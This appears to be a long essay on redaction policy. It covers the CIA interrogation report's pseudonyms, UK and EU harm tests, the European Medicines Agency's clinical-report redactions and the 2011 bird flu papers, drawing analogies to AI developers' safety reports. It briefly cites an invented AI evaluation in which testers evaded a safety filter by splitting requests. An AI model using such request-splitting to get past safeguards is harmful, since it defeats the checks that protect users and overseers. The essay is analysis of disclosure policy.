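One of the committee's main findings was that coercive interrogation had not produced the intelligence that the CIA said it could not have obtained otherwise. The staff checked 20 cases in which the CIA credited the techniques with stopping a plot or catching a suspect. They concluded that at least one of three things was true in every case: the government had separate information that led to the success, the detainee's information had played no part in it, or the plot was not a real threat.

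To accept the first of these explanations, a reader has to know that the useful information came from somewhere else. Officials told the Washington Post, in a passage quoted by Reason (2014), that the August redactions had removed material showing that information long credited to detainees had come from other sources, such as intercepted communications.

The government had a legitimate interest in withholding some of this material. Officials may classify intelligence sources and methods, and a report that traced an arrest to a particular intercept could warn others to stop using the same channel. But the cuts also removed evidence against the CIA's account of its own programme. The CIA took part in the review, and a reviewer might black out the same sentence to protect either an intercept or the agency's reputation.

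In many such cases, replacement text could protect the intercept and preserve the finding. Censors could write that the CIA had learned of a plot from a source unconnected with the detainee, without identifying the source. The date might also have to stay, since the finding is much stronger if the CIA had this information before the interrogation began.

### The dispute over fake names

The report referred to undercover CIA officers by pseudonyms, which let readers follow one person through the story without learning who that person was. The August version blacked out many of the pseudonyms as well. The Nation's *Senators to Obama* described them as created by the committee for this purpose, while the passage in Reason described them as supplied by the CIA.

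Three invented sentences show what a reader loses:

> ██████ had a record of violence before the agency hired him.
>
> ██████ ran the prison where a detainee died.
>
> ██████ told headquarters that the prison was well run.

The three redacted references could be to one man or three. If the editor writes "Officer A" in all three places, readers learn that the agency put a man with a violent past in charge of a prison where someone died, and then relied on his account of the death. If the bars cover different men, the facts are still bad but point to different failures. Replacing a name with a label removes the same amount of the original text as covering it with a bar.

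The percentage of a report that is redacted is therefore a poor guide to how much the redactions damage its argument. A name that appears 200 times in a 200,000-word report makes up 0.1 per cent of the text, but removing it could do more damage than removing a whole chapter of background.

Still, there is a serious argument for removing even pseudonyms. A foreign intelligence service that recognises Officer A from one episode can link him to every other episode where the pseudonym appears, and learn where he worked and with whom. This is the sounder version of the mosaic argument, because the inference is clear and the harm could be grave. Clapper did not make this argument in his statement, or give any separate reason for removing pseudonyms.

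emptywheel saw a different motive. A consistent name would also let readers draw up a list of everything an officer had done, including things that might have legal consequences, and the blog concluded that the CIA was hiding evidence of crimes. The accusation is hard to prove from black bars. But both the security argument and the accusation depend on the fact that a pseudonym connects one passage to another.

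The order allows officials to protect an undercover officer from exposure, but not to protect him or the agency from embarrassment. To follow both rules, an editor has to consider what each connection between facts about an officer adds. Connecting an officer's violent record to his later command of a prison supports a finding about management. If the same label also appears beside his next posting, it may only help someone identify him, and the editor can leave it out there.

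The published summary kept pseudonyms for two contractors, SWIGERT and DUNBAR. Because the pseudonyms stayed the same throughout, Feinstein could explain that the two men who developed the techniques also used them on detainees, judged whether those detainees were psychologically fit for more, and evaluated the programme as a whole. Their company received most of the programme's work, and the CIA paid the two men and the company more than $80 million. If black bars had replaced the pseudonyms, a reader might have thought that different contractors did these jobs and missed the conflict of interest.

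The summary also kept COBALT, a code name for one of the prisons, so readers could connect three facts about it without knowing which country it was in: the CIA put a junior officer in charge, a detainee died there in November 2002, apparently of hypothermia, and senior officials admitted that they knew little about the place.

Other labels were redacted. Senator Jay Rockefeller, a former chair of the committee, complained on the day of publication that the administration had supported an "unprecedented redaction of fake names" and that this hid important connections. Feinstein also said that the redactions limited what she could tell the Senate about officers with histories of violence and other serious problems.

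### The negotiated version

Unlike an ordinary requester, the committee had the full text, so it knew what every redaction covered and could ask for specific words back. It could also refuse to publish, and Feinstein did, although this was an awkward threat to use against an agency that she believed did not want the report to come out. Delay was also risky for her side because Republicans were expected to take control of the Senate.

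On 8 December the White House counsel, Neil Eggleston, sent Feinstein a version of the summary that was more than 93 per cent declassified. He wrote that the two sides had worked through over 400 of the committee's requests. Feinstein released it the next day with about 7 per cent still redacted, and told the Senate that the additions had not sacrificed intelligence sources or methods.

If she was right, officials had blacked out text in August that they could have released safely. They restored more than half of it within four months because someone who had read it kept asking.

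The percentages also cover only the summary, which is about a thirteenth as long as the full 6,700-page study. The committee did not publish the full study, but a reader who hears that the report is 93 per cent declassified could easily think that 93 per cent of the committee's work is public.

Rockefeller also told the Senate that the White House had, in some instances, asked the committee to remove the redaction marks as well as the text, so that readers could not tell anything was missing. He objected to these requests, which he found strange, but gave no details of the passages. The order lets an agency refuse to confirm that a record exists when its existence is itself classified, so a visible gap may sometimes reveal too much. The public knows about the requests because Rockefeller had seen the text before the cuts and was willing to speak about them.

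## How European harm tests are applied to clinical reports on medicines

Senator Feinstein got words restored to the interrogation summary by bargaining. In Britain and the European Union, a public body that wants to black out part of a requested document usually has to show that releasing the passage would do harm, and a tribunal or court can overrule it. The European Medicines Agency (EMA), which assesses medicines for the EU, has used this approach on reports written by drug companies. In those reports, as in an AI developer's risk report, a company presents the evidence that the product it wants to sell is safe.

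### The council's vehicles

In the leading British case, Christopher Hogan asked Oxford City Council for details of the vehicles it had registered and those it had sold, including make, model, registration mark and vehicle identification number (VIN). The council refused to release any of this. It relied on an exemption for information that would be likely to prejudice the prevention or detection of crime, because criminals can use VINs to give a stolen vehicle the identity of a legitimate one.

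In *Oxford City Council* (2005), the Information Commissioner ruled that the council could withhold the VINs but had to release everything else. The Commissioner also found that the council had broken the law by sending a refusal that did not consider the public interest. Hogan and the council both appealed.

The Information Tribunal's *Christopher Martin Hogan and Oxford City Council v IC* (2006) upheld the Commissioner's decision and set out the three-part harm test that British authorities still use. The first part identifies the interest at stake, which in this case was law enforcement. The second requires a real harm that disclosure would cause, and the tribunal found one because a vehicle identification number (VIN) is useful to someone cloning a vehicle. The third is likelihood. An authority can show either that disclosure "would" cause the harm, meaning that harm is more probable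 than not, or that it "would be likely to" cause it, meaning that there is a real and significant risk, even if the chance is below 50 per cent. The tribunal placed the VINs in the lower category.

This choice also affects the public interest balance. The more likely the harm, the more easily it outweighs the public's interest in knowing, so an authority that has proved only a significant risk starts with a weaker case for withholding. If the two sides are equal, the authority must release the information. In Oxford, the tribunal decided that releasing the VINs would give criminals more information than they could already find, and that this outweighed the case for disclosure. Hogan could, in effect, have the whole table of vehicles except the VIN column.

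The decision was close, mainly because many VINs were already public. The tribunal thought similar requests might succeed in future if VINs became easier to find online. A redaction can therefore pass the test one year and fail it a few years later, even if the document has not changed.

### How much evidence is enough

An authority can't prove what a future disclosure will cause, but it must show a logical connection between the disclosure and the harm. Its own belief that harm would follow isn't enough. The ICO gives the example of a parking dispute in the London borough of Hammersmith and Fulham. The council had revealed that it towed vehicles for certain types of illegal parking, but it withheld the detailed criteria because it believed that drivers who knew them would park illegally wherever they risked only a fine.

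The tribunal found no evidence that such drivers existed, since the fine was substantial anyway. Any who did could already make an educated guess from what the council had released. Full disclosure might even reduce illegal parking, if drivers learned that the council was more likely to tow them than they had thought.

AI developers make a similar argument when they say that describing a safeguard would help people get round it, and sometimes they are right. In the invented evaluation, testers had got past the filter by splitting requests, so the developer had evidence for each step in the argument. A developer that only imagined how someone might exploit a general description of the filter would be much closer to the parking officials' position.

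The Court of Appeal later endorsed the Hogan test and the burden it places on the authority, according to the Solicitors Journal's *Public interest versus commercial prejudice*. But the test can be easier to satisfy than it sounds, as the Upper Tribunal's *Ecotricity Ltd v (1) IC (2) APHA* (2026) shows. Ecotricity, a British company, asked the Animal and Plant Health Agency about a pig cull at a Norfolk farm in 2022. The agency refused even to confirm that it held any information.

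A lower tribunal had set aside most of the agency's long list of feared harms at this stage as too remote, including damage to foreign confidence in British pork. It kept two: rivals might gain an advantage over the farm's owner, and customers might stop buying from the owner. The owner gave no direct evidence. The tribunal relied on worries the owner's parent company had passed to the agency, and on testimony from an agency official, part of which it heard in private.

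Ecotricity objected that the information was already public. A local newspaper had quoted a spokesman for the owner confirming the cull, and drone footage of it was on YouTube. The lower tribunal replied that a motivated person's ability to identify the farm was very different from official confirmation by the government's own experts. In January 2026 the Upper Tribunal found no error of law in this and dismissed the appeal.

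The lower tribunal followed the right steps, but it accepted a claim of commercial harm based on second-hand evidence about a company that had already spoken to the press. The result of the test therefore depends heavily on how sceptical the person applying it is.

### The EU's duty to release the rest

The EU's access law, *Regulation (EC) No 1049/2001 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2001), gives EU citizens and residents a right to documents held by EU institutions, without having to give a reason. The right also covers documents the institutions receive from outside, which in principle would include safety reports that developers send to the European Commission under the EU's code of practice for AI models.

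Article 4 lists the exceptions. Like the US foreseeable harm rule, it looks at what disclosure would do: an institution must refuse access if disclosure "would undermine" a protected interest. What happens next depends on the interest:

- For public security, defence, international relations, economic policy and personal privacy, the refusal stands, and Article 4 provides no public interest balance.
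- For commercial interests (including intellectual property), legal advice, and inspections and audits, the institution must refuse unless there is "an overriding public interest in disclosure".

Under the EU's commercial rule, an institution has to withhold a passage when the harm and the public interest weigh the same, whereas a British authority would have to release it. Under the stricter security rule, if the trick for evading the invented filter counted as a threat to public security, an EU institution could not release it, however much the public would learn.

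If one of these exceptions covers only parts of a document, Article 4(6) says that "the remaining parts of the document shall be released". Under Article 4(7), an exception lasts only as long as the document's content justifies it. The normal maximum is 30 years, but privacy and commercial exceptions can last longer if necessary.

An institution that holds a company's document must consult the company before deciding whether to release it, unless the answer is already clear. The institution makes the decision and has 15 working days to answer an application. An applicant who disagrees with the decision can ask the institution to reconsider, then go to court or complain to the European Ombudsman, who investigates maladministration by EU bodies.

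The duty of partial release was still in dispute when the EU adopted this Regulation in May 2001. In November 1997 the Council, where member governments meet, had refused to give Heidi Hautala, a Finnish member of the European Parliament, a report on exports of conventional weapons. According to Agence Europe's *Appeal hearing in case opposing MEP to Council*, the Council said the report contained sensitive information that would harm the EU's relations with other countries. A lower court annulled the refusal because the Council had not considered releasing part of the report.

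The Council appealed with support from Spain, while Finland, Denmark, Sweden and the United Kingdom backed Hautala. The Council argued that the access rules then in force gave people a right to documents but not to the information in them. It also insisted that blanking out parts of a document turned it into a completely new one. Hautala called this second argument "formalistic and unacceptable" in Statewatch's *Hautala case in court*.

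The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU), the EU's highest court, ruled against the Council in December 2001. The older rules neither required nor forbade partial access, so the Court reasoned from their purpose, according to a summary of *Council v Hautala and others*. The rules aimed to give the public the widest possible access, which meant the Court had to read exceptions strictly. Under the principle of proportionality, an exception can also go no further than is appropriate and necessary to achieve its aim, which here was to protect foreign relations. Withholding paragraphs that could not harm foreign relations did not serve that aim, so the Council had to consider releasing them.

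This argument doesn't depend on a special clause about redaction. It applies equally to a company that withholds a whole risk report to protect one security measure, even though EU proportionality law doesn't bind the company.

In a later case, the institutions argued that proportionality did not require them to produce an edited version that would consist almost entirely of blank pages. The Court rejected this argument too, according to *European Court underlines public access rights* by the digital rights group EDRi. An institution must at least examine whether it can release part of the document, and a court will annul a refusal if the institution skips that step. The institution might still find that nothing useful would remain, much as the D.C. Circuit accepted in *Mead Data* that redacting some documents would leave only meaningless words.

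### How companies propose redactions

A drug company that wants to sell a medicine across the EU sends clinical reports to the European Medicines Agency (EMA). These reports describe how the company ran its trials and give the safety and efficacy results. Doctors and independent researchers want the reports so they can check the company's conclusions. Companies have often regarded the reports as trade secrets.

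After a 2010 decision by the European Ombudsman, EMA said that it did not consider trial data commercially confidential and began releasing reports on request, according to Mondaq's *Transparency of pre-clinical and clinical trial data in the EU*. The Ombudsman later asked why EMA had deleted certain information from reports when some of it did not appear to be confidential. EMA replied that there was no agreed or binding definition of commercially confidential information, according to BioPharm International's *EMA Responds to Questions about Confidential Information*.

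Under Policy 0070, EMA publishes clinical reports without waiting for a request. The website opened in October 2016. A company can ask to redact commercial information, and the request goes through four steps:

1. The company submits a version of each report that shows every redaction it wants, with a table that justifies each one.
2. EMA reviews the proposals and tells the company which redactions it would accept or reject.
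3. The company revises its documents, and EMA gives its conclusion on the whole set. The company then has seven days to agree in writing.
4. The company applies the agreed redactions and submits a final version, which EMA publishes.

EMA considers clinical data generally not commercially confidential, although a report may contain some confidential details. A company can't claim confidentiality for anything already public, such as facts in the official product information for doctors. Mondaq's *Relaunch of the EMA's policy on the proactive publication of clinical data* explains that EMA also doesn't let companies redact entire paragraphs or pages. The black bar in the over-redacted version of the invented evaluation would probably fail for this reason alone, since it covers several complete sentences.

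Readers can see where each redaction is and what kind it is. EMA's *Clinical data publication* describes a black box with a red "CCI" label for commercially confidential information, and a light blue box with a black "PPD" label for personal data. This matters because a black box over part of a trial's results might raise suspicion about the drug, while a blue box over a patient's details does not. EMA also publishes the company's account of how it anonymized patient data and how this affected the data's usefulness, so researchers can take this into account when they use the report.

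### How many proposals survive

In its first year of publishing clinical data, to October 2017, EMA released data for 50 medicines. It accepted 24 per cent of the commercial redactions that companies proposed. The site had 3,641 users, who downloaded documents more than 80,000 times.

In 2022 EMA published data from 46 regulatory procedures for Covid-19 products, and companies proposed commercial redactions in only seven of them. EMA accepted at least some of the proposals in three of those seven. It put the share of commercially redacted material at 0.01 per cent, the same as in its 2018 annual report. That figure does not include redactions of personal data.

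EMA, which had the full text, asked companies to justify their proposed redactions and rejected about three-quarters of those from the first year. In the Covid procedures, it rejected proposals mainly because the information was already public or because the company had not justified the redaction well enough. A proposal rejected for the second reason may still have covered a real secret that the company explained poorly.

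The drop in requests is also hard to interpret. Companies may have learned that weak claims fail, or they may have been unusually willing to publish data on Covid vaccines and treatments because public attention was so high.

The figure of 0.01 per cent needs the same caution as the CIA's 15 per cent, but it is more reassuring because someone outside the company has compared the removals with the text. A report that casts doubt on a medicine may also embarrass EMA, which assessed it. But EMA gains nothing from protecting one company's lead over another, so it can be sceptical about the commercial claims at issue here.

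Reviewing redactions takes staff time, and EMA has not always kept Policy 0070 running. It suspended publication in 2018, apart from a programme for Covid-19 products, and relaunched the policy in phases from September 2023. People could still request reports under the Regulation in the meantime, because that right comes from legislation rather than the agency's own policy. EMA previously aimed to publish within 60 days of the European Commission's decision on a medicine, but under the relaunched policy it has 120 days from its scientific committee's opinion.

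In August 2026 EMA's website still described the same system of justified proposals, agency review and labelled boxes. The policy also includes plans to publish data on individual patients, but EMA suggested at the relaunch that this was unlikely to start soon, according to Mondaq's *EMA relaunches Policy 0070 on publication of clinical data*.

### The claim that a whole report was confidential

PTC Therapeutics, a drug company, tried to avoid this passage-by-passage work altogether. After it won conditional authorisation for Translarna, a medicine for a very rare disease, another pharmaceutical company asked EMA for one of the study reports in PTC's application, according to Jacobacci's *CJEU, C-175/18 P*. EMA decided to release the report with some redactions, and *The right of the public to access documents* (2020), a post on the intellectual property blog The IPKat, describes the withheld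 portion as very small.

PTC argued that EMA should have presumed the entire report confidential. Such a general presumption lets an institution refuse a whole category of documents without examining each one. In practice, it would have turned the harm test for clinical reports into something close to a class exemption, and PTC would not have had to explain which paragraphs a competitor could use or how.

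The General Court (2018), the EU's lower court, held that no presumption of confidentiality applied, and PTC appealed to the CJEU. In September 2019, Advocate General Hogan, who advises the CJEU, recommended accepting the presumption (Kelly and Ewert, 2019, *Clinical Trial Data Are Presumptively Confidential, Opines EU Advocate General*). The CJEU usually takes such advice seriously, but it ruled against PTC on 22 January 2020.

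The Court held that EMA did not have to use a general presumption. It could examine the report itself and decide which parts, if any, needed protection. A company that objected to release had to explain the nature, purpose and scope of the data it wanted to keep secret, and how releasing them would harm its commercial interests. PTC had not shown any such concrete harm, so its objection failed. The Court reached the same result that day in a case brought by MSD Animal Health Innovation and another company over toxicology reports on a veterinary medicine.

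PTC's report may well have contained information that a rival would have wanted. PTC lost because it tried to protect the whole report, including material that it could not plausibly link to any loss. EMA could have tested a narrower claim, such as one about an unpublished laboratory method. Anthropic's intellectual property ground encourages broad claims like PTC's.

### When a competitor asks

The drug industry's strongest objection is that openness helps rivals as much as doctors. A company may spend years and a great deal of money on a trial, and a competitor can then read the report for almost nothing. The competitor might copy a trial design that regulators have already accepted, avoid the first company's mistakes, or use the data to support an application in a country that gives such data little protection. This worry is realistic, since the requester in PTC's case was a drug company.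 EMA couldn't refuse the request on that ground, because applicants under the Regulation don't have to say why they want a document.

After the ruling, the think tank cep made a version of this criticism in *Third-party Access to Documents of the EU Medicines Agency*. It accepted that the judgment served transparency but complained that the Court had recognised the risk of misuse without taking appropriate action.

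The law already protects details that would really help a rival, provided the company identifies them and explains how they would help. EMA also restricts downloads from its site to non-commercial research, but this is a weak defence by itself because a company that learns from a rival's trial leaves little evidence of it. The better argument for publication is that the trial results that help rivals also let outsiders check whether a medicine is safe. If usefulness to competitors were enough to keep results secret, companies could withhold almost any good evidence about their own products.

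Redaction can't solve the problem when the same result is both essential to the safety argument and valuable to a competitor. An EU institution would then have to decide whether there was an overriding public interest in disclosure. PTC's case did not settle how to weigh these interests, because PTC did not prove any harm that could be weighed against the public interest.

Companies can also protect confidential information by leaving it out of the report. In Citeline's *Protecting CCI And Partnership Submissions For EMA’s Clinical Data Publication Policy*, a senior official at Janssen, a drug company, advised that this is the safest way to stop EMA publishing it. Leaving out irrelevant details is sensible and avoids arguments, but leaving out anything that affects the conclusions would be silent omission.

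EMA has some protection against thin reports because a company needs its approval. If a report lacks evidence that the assessors need, they can ask for it, and they can recommend against the medicine if they don't get it. A developer that writes a safety report only for publication has no reader with these powers. If an outside reviewer checked the developer's redactions strictly but had no power to ask for missing evidence, the developer would have a reason to write a thinner report.

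## The bird flu papers of 2011 and findings that could not be separated

Drug companies can often remove a secret laboratory method from a clinical report without hiding the results that doctors need. In late 2011 a US advisory board tried something similar with two unpublished papers on bird flu, and gave up after four months. The details it wanted to remove could have helped someone make a dangerous virus, but health officials could also have used them to watch for one in nature.

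The H5N1 virus mostly infects birds. Few people catch it, but about 59 per cent of known patients had died, according to an article by board members reprinted in the Institute of Medicine and National Research Council's *Perspectives on Research with H5N1 Avian Influenza* (2013). It did not spread easily between people, and scientists were unsure whether it ever could. Two research teams then produced modified versions that spread through the air between ferrets, which flu researchers often use as stand-ins for humans. Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin-Madison submitted his team's paper to *Nature*, and Ron Fouchier of Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam submitted his to *Science*. The US National Institutes of Health (NIH) had funded both teams.

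### The request to the journals

The National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) advises the US government on biological research that people could misuse. In *H5N1*, Ehrlich (2014), a retired judge who sat on the board, recalls that White House security staff saw the manuscripts and raised concerns with the Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), which asked the board for advice. Eight members received copies by courier on 12 October 2011, with instructions to destroy them after review. The rest of the 22 voting members soon joined the review, according to Scientific American's *Biosecurity Panel Flailed in Oversight of Mutant Bird Flu*.

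On 30 November the board asked *Science* to delete the specific mutations and the details of Fouchier's methods. NIH announced the recommendation for both papers on 20 December. The board recommended that the journals publish the general conclusions but leave out anything that would let someone repeat the experiments. It also recommended that the authors explain the public health benefits of the work and the safety measures in their laboratories.

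The board was unanimous in its recommendation, which its members called unprecedented in the life sciences. They had named the harm, judged it unusually large and looked for a version of the papers that would still warn the world about H5N1. NIH had also announced the cuts publicly, so readers would have known the published papers were incomplete.

But the board had no legal power over publication, as Epstein (2025) points out in *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. HHS could only pass the board's advice to the authors and editors. The department had once before tried and failed to discourage a journal from publishing a paper on security grounds, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Publishing Scientific Papers with Potential Security Risks*.

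### Details that were both useful and dangerous

The conclusion was also sensitive, although the board's plan treated only the details as unsafe to publish. Anyone who wanted to make such a virus could learn from the conclusion that it was possible. The board wanted the conclusion published anyway because governments needed to know that H5N1 might start a pandemic.

It was also too late to keep the conclusion secret. Fouchier had described his research at a scientific conference in September and then to journalists, according to a statement by the editor of *Science* in Bionity's *U.S. National Science Advisory Board for Biosecurity (NSABB) recommends Science to publish*. The manuscripts had also gone to the journals' reviewers and several government offices. Scientists often share early results at seminars and conferences, and the Congressional Research Service noted that a government may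 be unable to restrict those results later.

The details were harder still to replace, because some experts thought that laboratories monitoring H5N1 in birds could look for the mutations in the papers and get early warning of a pandemic. Replacing the mutations with "certain genetic changes" would have been of little use to a laboratory in Indonesia that had to decide which changes to look for. The laboratory needed the names of the mutations, whereas readers of the Senate's interrogation report could follow an officer identified only by a label.

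Other experts doubted that the list of mutations was so useful, because they thought that existing surveillance was too weak to use it and that laboratories might miss different mutations with the same effect. Kawaoka himself thought it more important to look for dangerous traits than for specific genetic changes, which somewhat weakens the case for publishing the list.

He still opposed redaction. In an interview with *Science* quoted by The Manitoban, he argued that it would make the information harder for legitimate scientists to get "while failing to provide a barrier to those who would do harm". He had a point about the barrier, since the conclusion was public and other skilled virologists might reach it on their own. But redaction can be worthwhile even if it only delays some people, and the board feared a very large harm.

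The virologist Vincent Racaniello had a different objection, which Zimmer (2011) published that December in *Should the new flu stay secret or does secrecy kill*. Racaniello argued that the best experiments often come from unknown scientists who take an interest in a problem and bring a fresh view to it. A list of approved readers would probably leave these people out, because nobody could know in advance that they needed the details.

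### No lawful way to share the rest

The plan therefore depended on restricted access. The US government said in December that it was working on a secure way to give the missing details to people who legitimately needed them. The editors of *Nature* and *Science* reserved judgement on the redactions until they knew how this would work, according to Scientific American's *Call to Censor Bird Flu Studies Draws Fire*. The security scholar John Steinbruner was frustrated that no such system existed. He and his colleagues had studied a similar scenario about five years earlier and concluded that the government would need to build one.

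Someone had to decide who counted as a legitimate researcher in every country where H5N1 was circulating, and keep deciding as new people entered the field. Someone also had to store the papers and stop approved readers from passing the details on or publishing new work that revealed them.

Export control law made this much harder. The United States restricts the export of equipment and information that could help someone make weapons. Basic research is normally exempt, but only if scientists share the results openly. When the two teams reluctantly agreed to limit distribution, their papers lost the exemption, according to WRVO's *Bird Flu Studies Mired In Export Control Law Limbo* (2012). It then became illegal to send the details to foreign colleagues without a licence. When the board met again in March, foreign experts could read the revised papers only because the US and Dutch governments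 had issued special licences. The experts read paper copies and had to hand them back.

Records law was another obstacle to sharing the full papers only with approved readers. If a federal agency had kept the papers, anyone could have requested copies under the Freedom of Information Act. The papers were not classified, so the national security exemption would not have covered them, and officials would have needed another exemption to withhold them. Under a 1985 presidential directive, classification was the proper way to restrict federally funded basic research, and unclassified research was supposed to stay open. The board was trying to restrict the papers without classifying them, and there were hardly any rules for doing that.

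There was also an international problem, because researchers depend on countries with H5N1 outbreaks for virus samples. Under a World Health Organization (WHO) agreement that took effect in May 2011, countries that share samples should also share in the benefits. A country that sent samples abroad but could not read the results might stop sending them.

Accounts differ on how close the government came to finding a way to share the details with only some people. Michael Imperiale, a microbiologist on the board, told NPR that officials had said "it wouldn't be possible." In NSABB's November 2012 draft report, *Attributes of Highly Pathogenic Avian Influenza H5N1 Research*, the board wrote that officials had not yet identified a suitable system but were still exploring one. HHS eventually rejected the idea as infeasible for these two papers. On either account, the board had no working system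 in March, so redacting the details would have meant withholding them from almost everyone.

### The reversal in March 2012

In February, 22 experts met at the WHO in Geneva and concluded that publishing the full papers later would do more for public health than publishing partial versions urgently, according to the Los Angeles Times' *WHO on bird flu research* (2012). The group was not impartial, since it included Fouchier, Kawaoka and Anthony Fauci, the head of the NIH institute that had funded them. But it heard data that the board had not seen, and both teams then revised their papers.

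The board met again on 29 and 30 March and received new information about the virus in the wild and a classified security briefing. According to NSABB's *Findings and Recommendations* (2012), the board voted unanimously for full publication of Kawaoka's revised paper. It voted 12 to 6 to recommend communicating the data, methods and conclusions in Fouchier's paper after some scientific clarifications.

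The majority thought that the revised papers would not enable anyone to misuse the research in the near term. They believed that neither paper described a virus that was both highly lethal and able to spread through the air between ferrets. They also now considered the mutations more useful for surveillance and vaccine planning, and feared that other countries would resent the United States for withholding health information.

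The six dissenters read Fouchier's data differently. They thought his virus could spread through the air and appeared to be as dangerous as the natural strain, so the paper would help someone misuse the research soon. They also doubted the benefits, because viruses in nature might evolve along other routes and the surveillance systems of the time were unlikely to catch a highly transmissible strain before it had spread. Both sides had the same full text and briefing, yet they disagreed about how dangerous the virus was as well as how to weigh the danger. So an outside reader with complete access can check what a redaction covers, but may not be able to settle whether it is justified.

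The majority still said that Fouchier should not add any information that would help someone build a highly lethal virus that could spread between mammals. They also urged the government to build a system for sharing sensitive findings quickly, because they expected more such papers soon.

It is hard to tell how much the missing system influenced the vote, because the board never said how much weight it gave each factor. WRVO reported that the choice between publishing fully and not publishing at all was one big reason for the change. In its findings, the majority relied on the revised data and the benefits of publication. If the lack of a system was decisive, the board found only that there was no practical way to protect the details, not that they were safe.

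One dissenter, the epidemiologist Michael Osterholm, complained to NIH in April that the process was flawed. CIDRAP's *NIH rejects charge it slanted the H5N1 agenda for NSABB* reports his charge that the agency was "kicking the can down the road" on the larger policy questions. An NIH official replied that members had received the draft agenda in advance and she could find no comments from him. Ehrlich later argued that an agency that funds a study has a stake in seeing it published, and that its role in such reviews should be limited. She also thought secrecy had damaged the board, because members could not correct leaks and mistaken press reports without breaking confidentiality.

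Fouchier still faced Dutch export controls after the board's vote. He told NPR that *Science* would have a constitutional right to publish his revised paper as soon as he submitted it, and that the Dutch authorities wanted to prevent this. The paper appeared in June, a month after Kawaoka's.

The editors of *Science* supported an international system for giving restricted findings to people who needed them. But the editors of *Nature*, who had commissioned their own assessment of the risks and benefits, decided not to consider redacting key details or limiting access to selected readers in future.

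### The toxin without its gene sequence

In October 2013 scientists in California published two papers about a toxin from a baby with botulism, a paralysing illness caused by bacteria. Botulinum toxins are the most poisonous substances known. Doctors treat botulism with antitoxins, each of which works against certain types of the toxin. The scientists reported that the baby's toxin was a new type that existing antitoxins did not neutralise. They published this finding but withheld the toxin's gene sequence until a treatment was available.

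This was a much cleaner separation than the board had attempted. A gene sequence is a single block of data, which scientists usually deposit in a public database, so the authors could leave it out and keep their argument intact. Readers could still learn about the patient, the tests and the threat, including what a doctor treating the next patient needed to know, that the usual antitoxin might fail. The reason for secrecy would also lapse once there was a treatment.

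The sequence did matter to scientists who wanted to check whether the toxin was really new. *Novel Botulinum Neurotoxins*, a later review, reports that researchers analysed the gene and found the toxin was a hybrid of two known types. A further study found that existing antitoxins could neutralise it after all, though much less efficiently than they neutralised the familiar toxins. Scientists renamed the toxin to show that it was a hybrid.

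The original authors had good reason to call the toxin a new type, since it met the usual criteria, including the failure of a US Army antitoxin in the standard test. But the case for withholding the sequence depended on the belief that no treatment existed, and other laboratories could not examine that belief properly without the sequence or a sample of the bacteria. With only the published papers, they could not compare the gene with known ones or design a genetic test to detect it.

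A redaction can therefore leave a document readable but remove what outsiders need to check it. The authors could have partly avoided this by giving the sequence to several independent laboratories at the start. The later findings do not prove that the authors should have published the sequence in 2013, because a sequence can still be dangerous when an antitoxin exists but works poorly.

### Reading rooms for chemical accident data

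The bird flu board needed a legal system for restricted access, and Congress had created one for information about chemical accidents twelve years earlier. Under the Clean Air Act, US plants that hold large amounts of dangerous chemicals must send the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) a plan that includes a worst-case scenario, which estimates how far a toxic cloud or explosion could reach and how many people live within that distance. Neighbours have an interest in this information, but it could also help a terrorist choose a target.

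The EPA had intended to put the plans online. After security officials objected, Congress passed the Chemical Safety Information, Site Security and Fuels Regulatory Relief Act in August 1999. A year later, the government issued rules that provided for at least 50 reading rooms around the country. After showing identification and signing in, visitors could read the worst-case scenarios on paper and take notes, but they could not copy the documents. Each visitor could see the data for ten plants a month anywhere in the country, as well as for plants that could affect the area where they lived or worked.

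These rules limited how much data each person could see and did not require officials to decide who had a good reason to read it. A resident could look up the factory near her home in one visit, while anyone compiling a national list of the deadliest targets would need years or many helpers. This is a sensible answer to the mosaic argument, because the greatest danger came from comparing thousands of plants, and the rules made that slow.

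The limits also slowed honest researchers. Someone who wanted to compare 1,200 plants outside her own area would have needed ten years. Residents who lived far from a reading room, or could not take a day off work, had difficulty using their right.

The same system would not have worked for the bird flu papers. A hostile reader could have copied what they needed by hand in one visit, and many of the people with the best reasons to read the papers were in Asia. The chemical data was also easier to handle because plants reported it in a standard form in a separate part of each plan, and Congress had settled the records law question in advance. The bird flu board was looking for an access system when the papers were already at the journals.

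### Recognising what cannot be separated

An editor who suspects that the useful and dangerous parts of a document cannot be separated can test this by trying to write the replacement text. If every wording that removes the danger also removes what readers need, they are the same part, as they were with the bird flu mutations. American records lawyers might call such material "inextricably intertwined", even though an editor could have quickly cut the mutations from the papers.

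In the invented AI evaluation, replacement text worked for the filter trick. If the trick were so obvious that any honest description of its difficulty revealed it, the editor would face the same problem the board faced with the bird flu papers. Editors face similar choices in the biology sections of system cards.

Sometimes a document's conclusion is itself sensitive because it reveals that a goal is possible. Removing the methods then protects only against people who could not work them out even with that knowledge. An editor should ask a specialist how much work the knowledge saves, since this may range from almost nothing to a great deal depending on the field.

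Redactors should also check whether outsiders can still test the main claim. The botulinum papers were clear without the sequence, but readers had to trust the authors that the toxin was new. If the redacted evidence is also what justifies the secrecy, outsiders cannot discover that the secrecy is no longer needed.

Other warning signs lie outside the document. Copies may already have reached people with no duty to keep them confidential, so a redaction would mostly affect readers who were not going to misuse the material. The plan may also depend on showing the full version to selected readers when nobody has the authority, staff or legal permission to do so. An editor should settle that before publishing, because a promise of future access doesn't help a researcher who needs the details now.

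In its November report, NSABB listed four features of bird flu research that might justify restricting how scientists communicate it: the research creates a virus that could do substantial harm, the harm could come soon, countermeasures are weak or unavailable, and someone could misuse the work with little extra information or skill. These are good criteria for assessing danger, though the board admitted that each requires judgement. An editor could not use them to decide whether a paper would still be worth reading after redaction.

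### The choices that remain

When an organisation cannot separate the findings from the sensitive details, it can publish everything, as the journals eventually did. This makes sense if harm is unlikely, if the information is already public, or if many unknown people need the details to protect themselves. It makes much less sense as a default for an organisation that failed to arrange an alternative.

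It can also delay publication. NSABB suggested waiting, in some cases, until countermeasures had been developed and made widely available. A delay works best when it is tied to a specific event, such as the development of a new antitoxin or the repair of a software filter, and when someone outside the organisation can tell whether it has happened. Without such a condition, a delay can turn into full withholding that nobody decided on.

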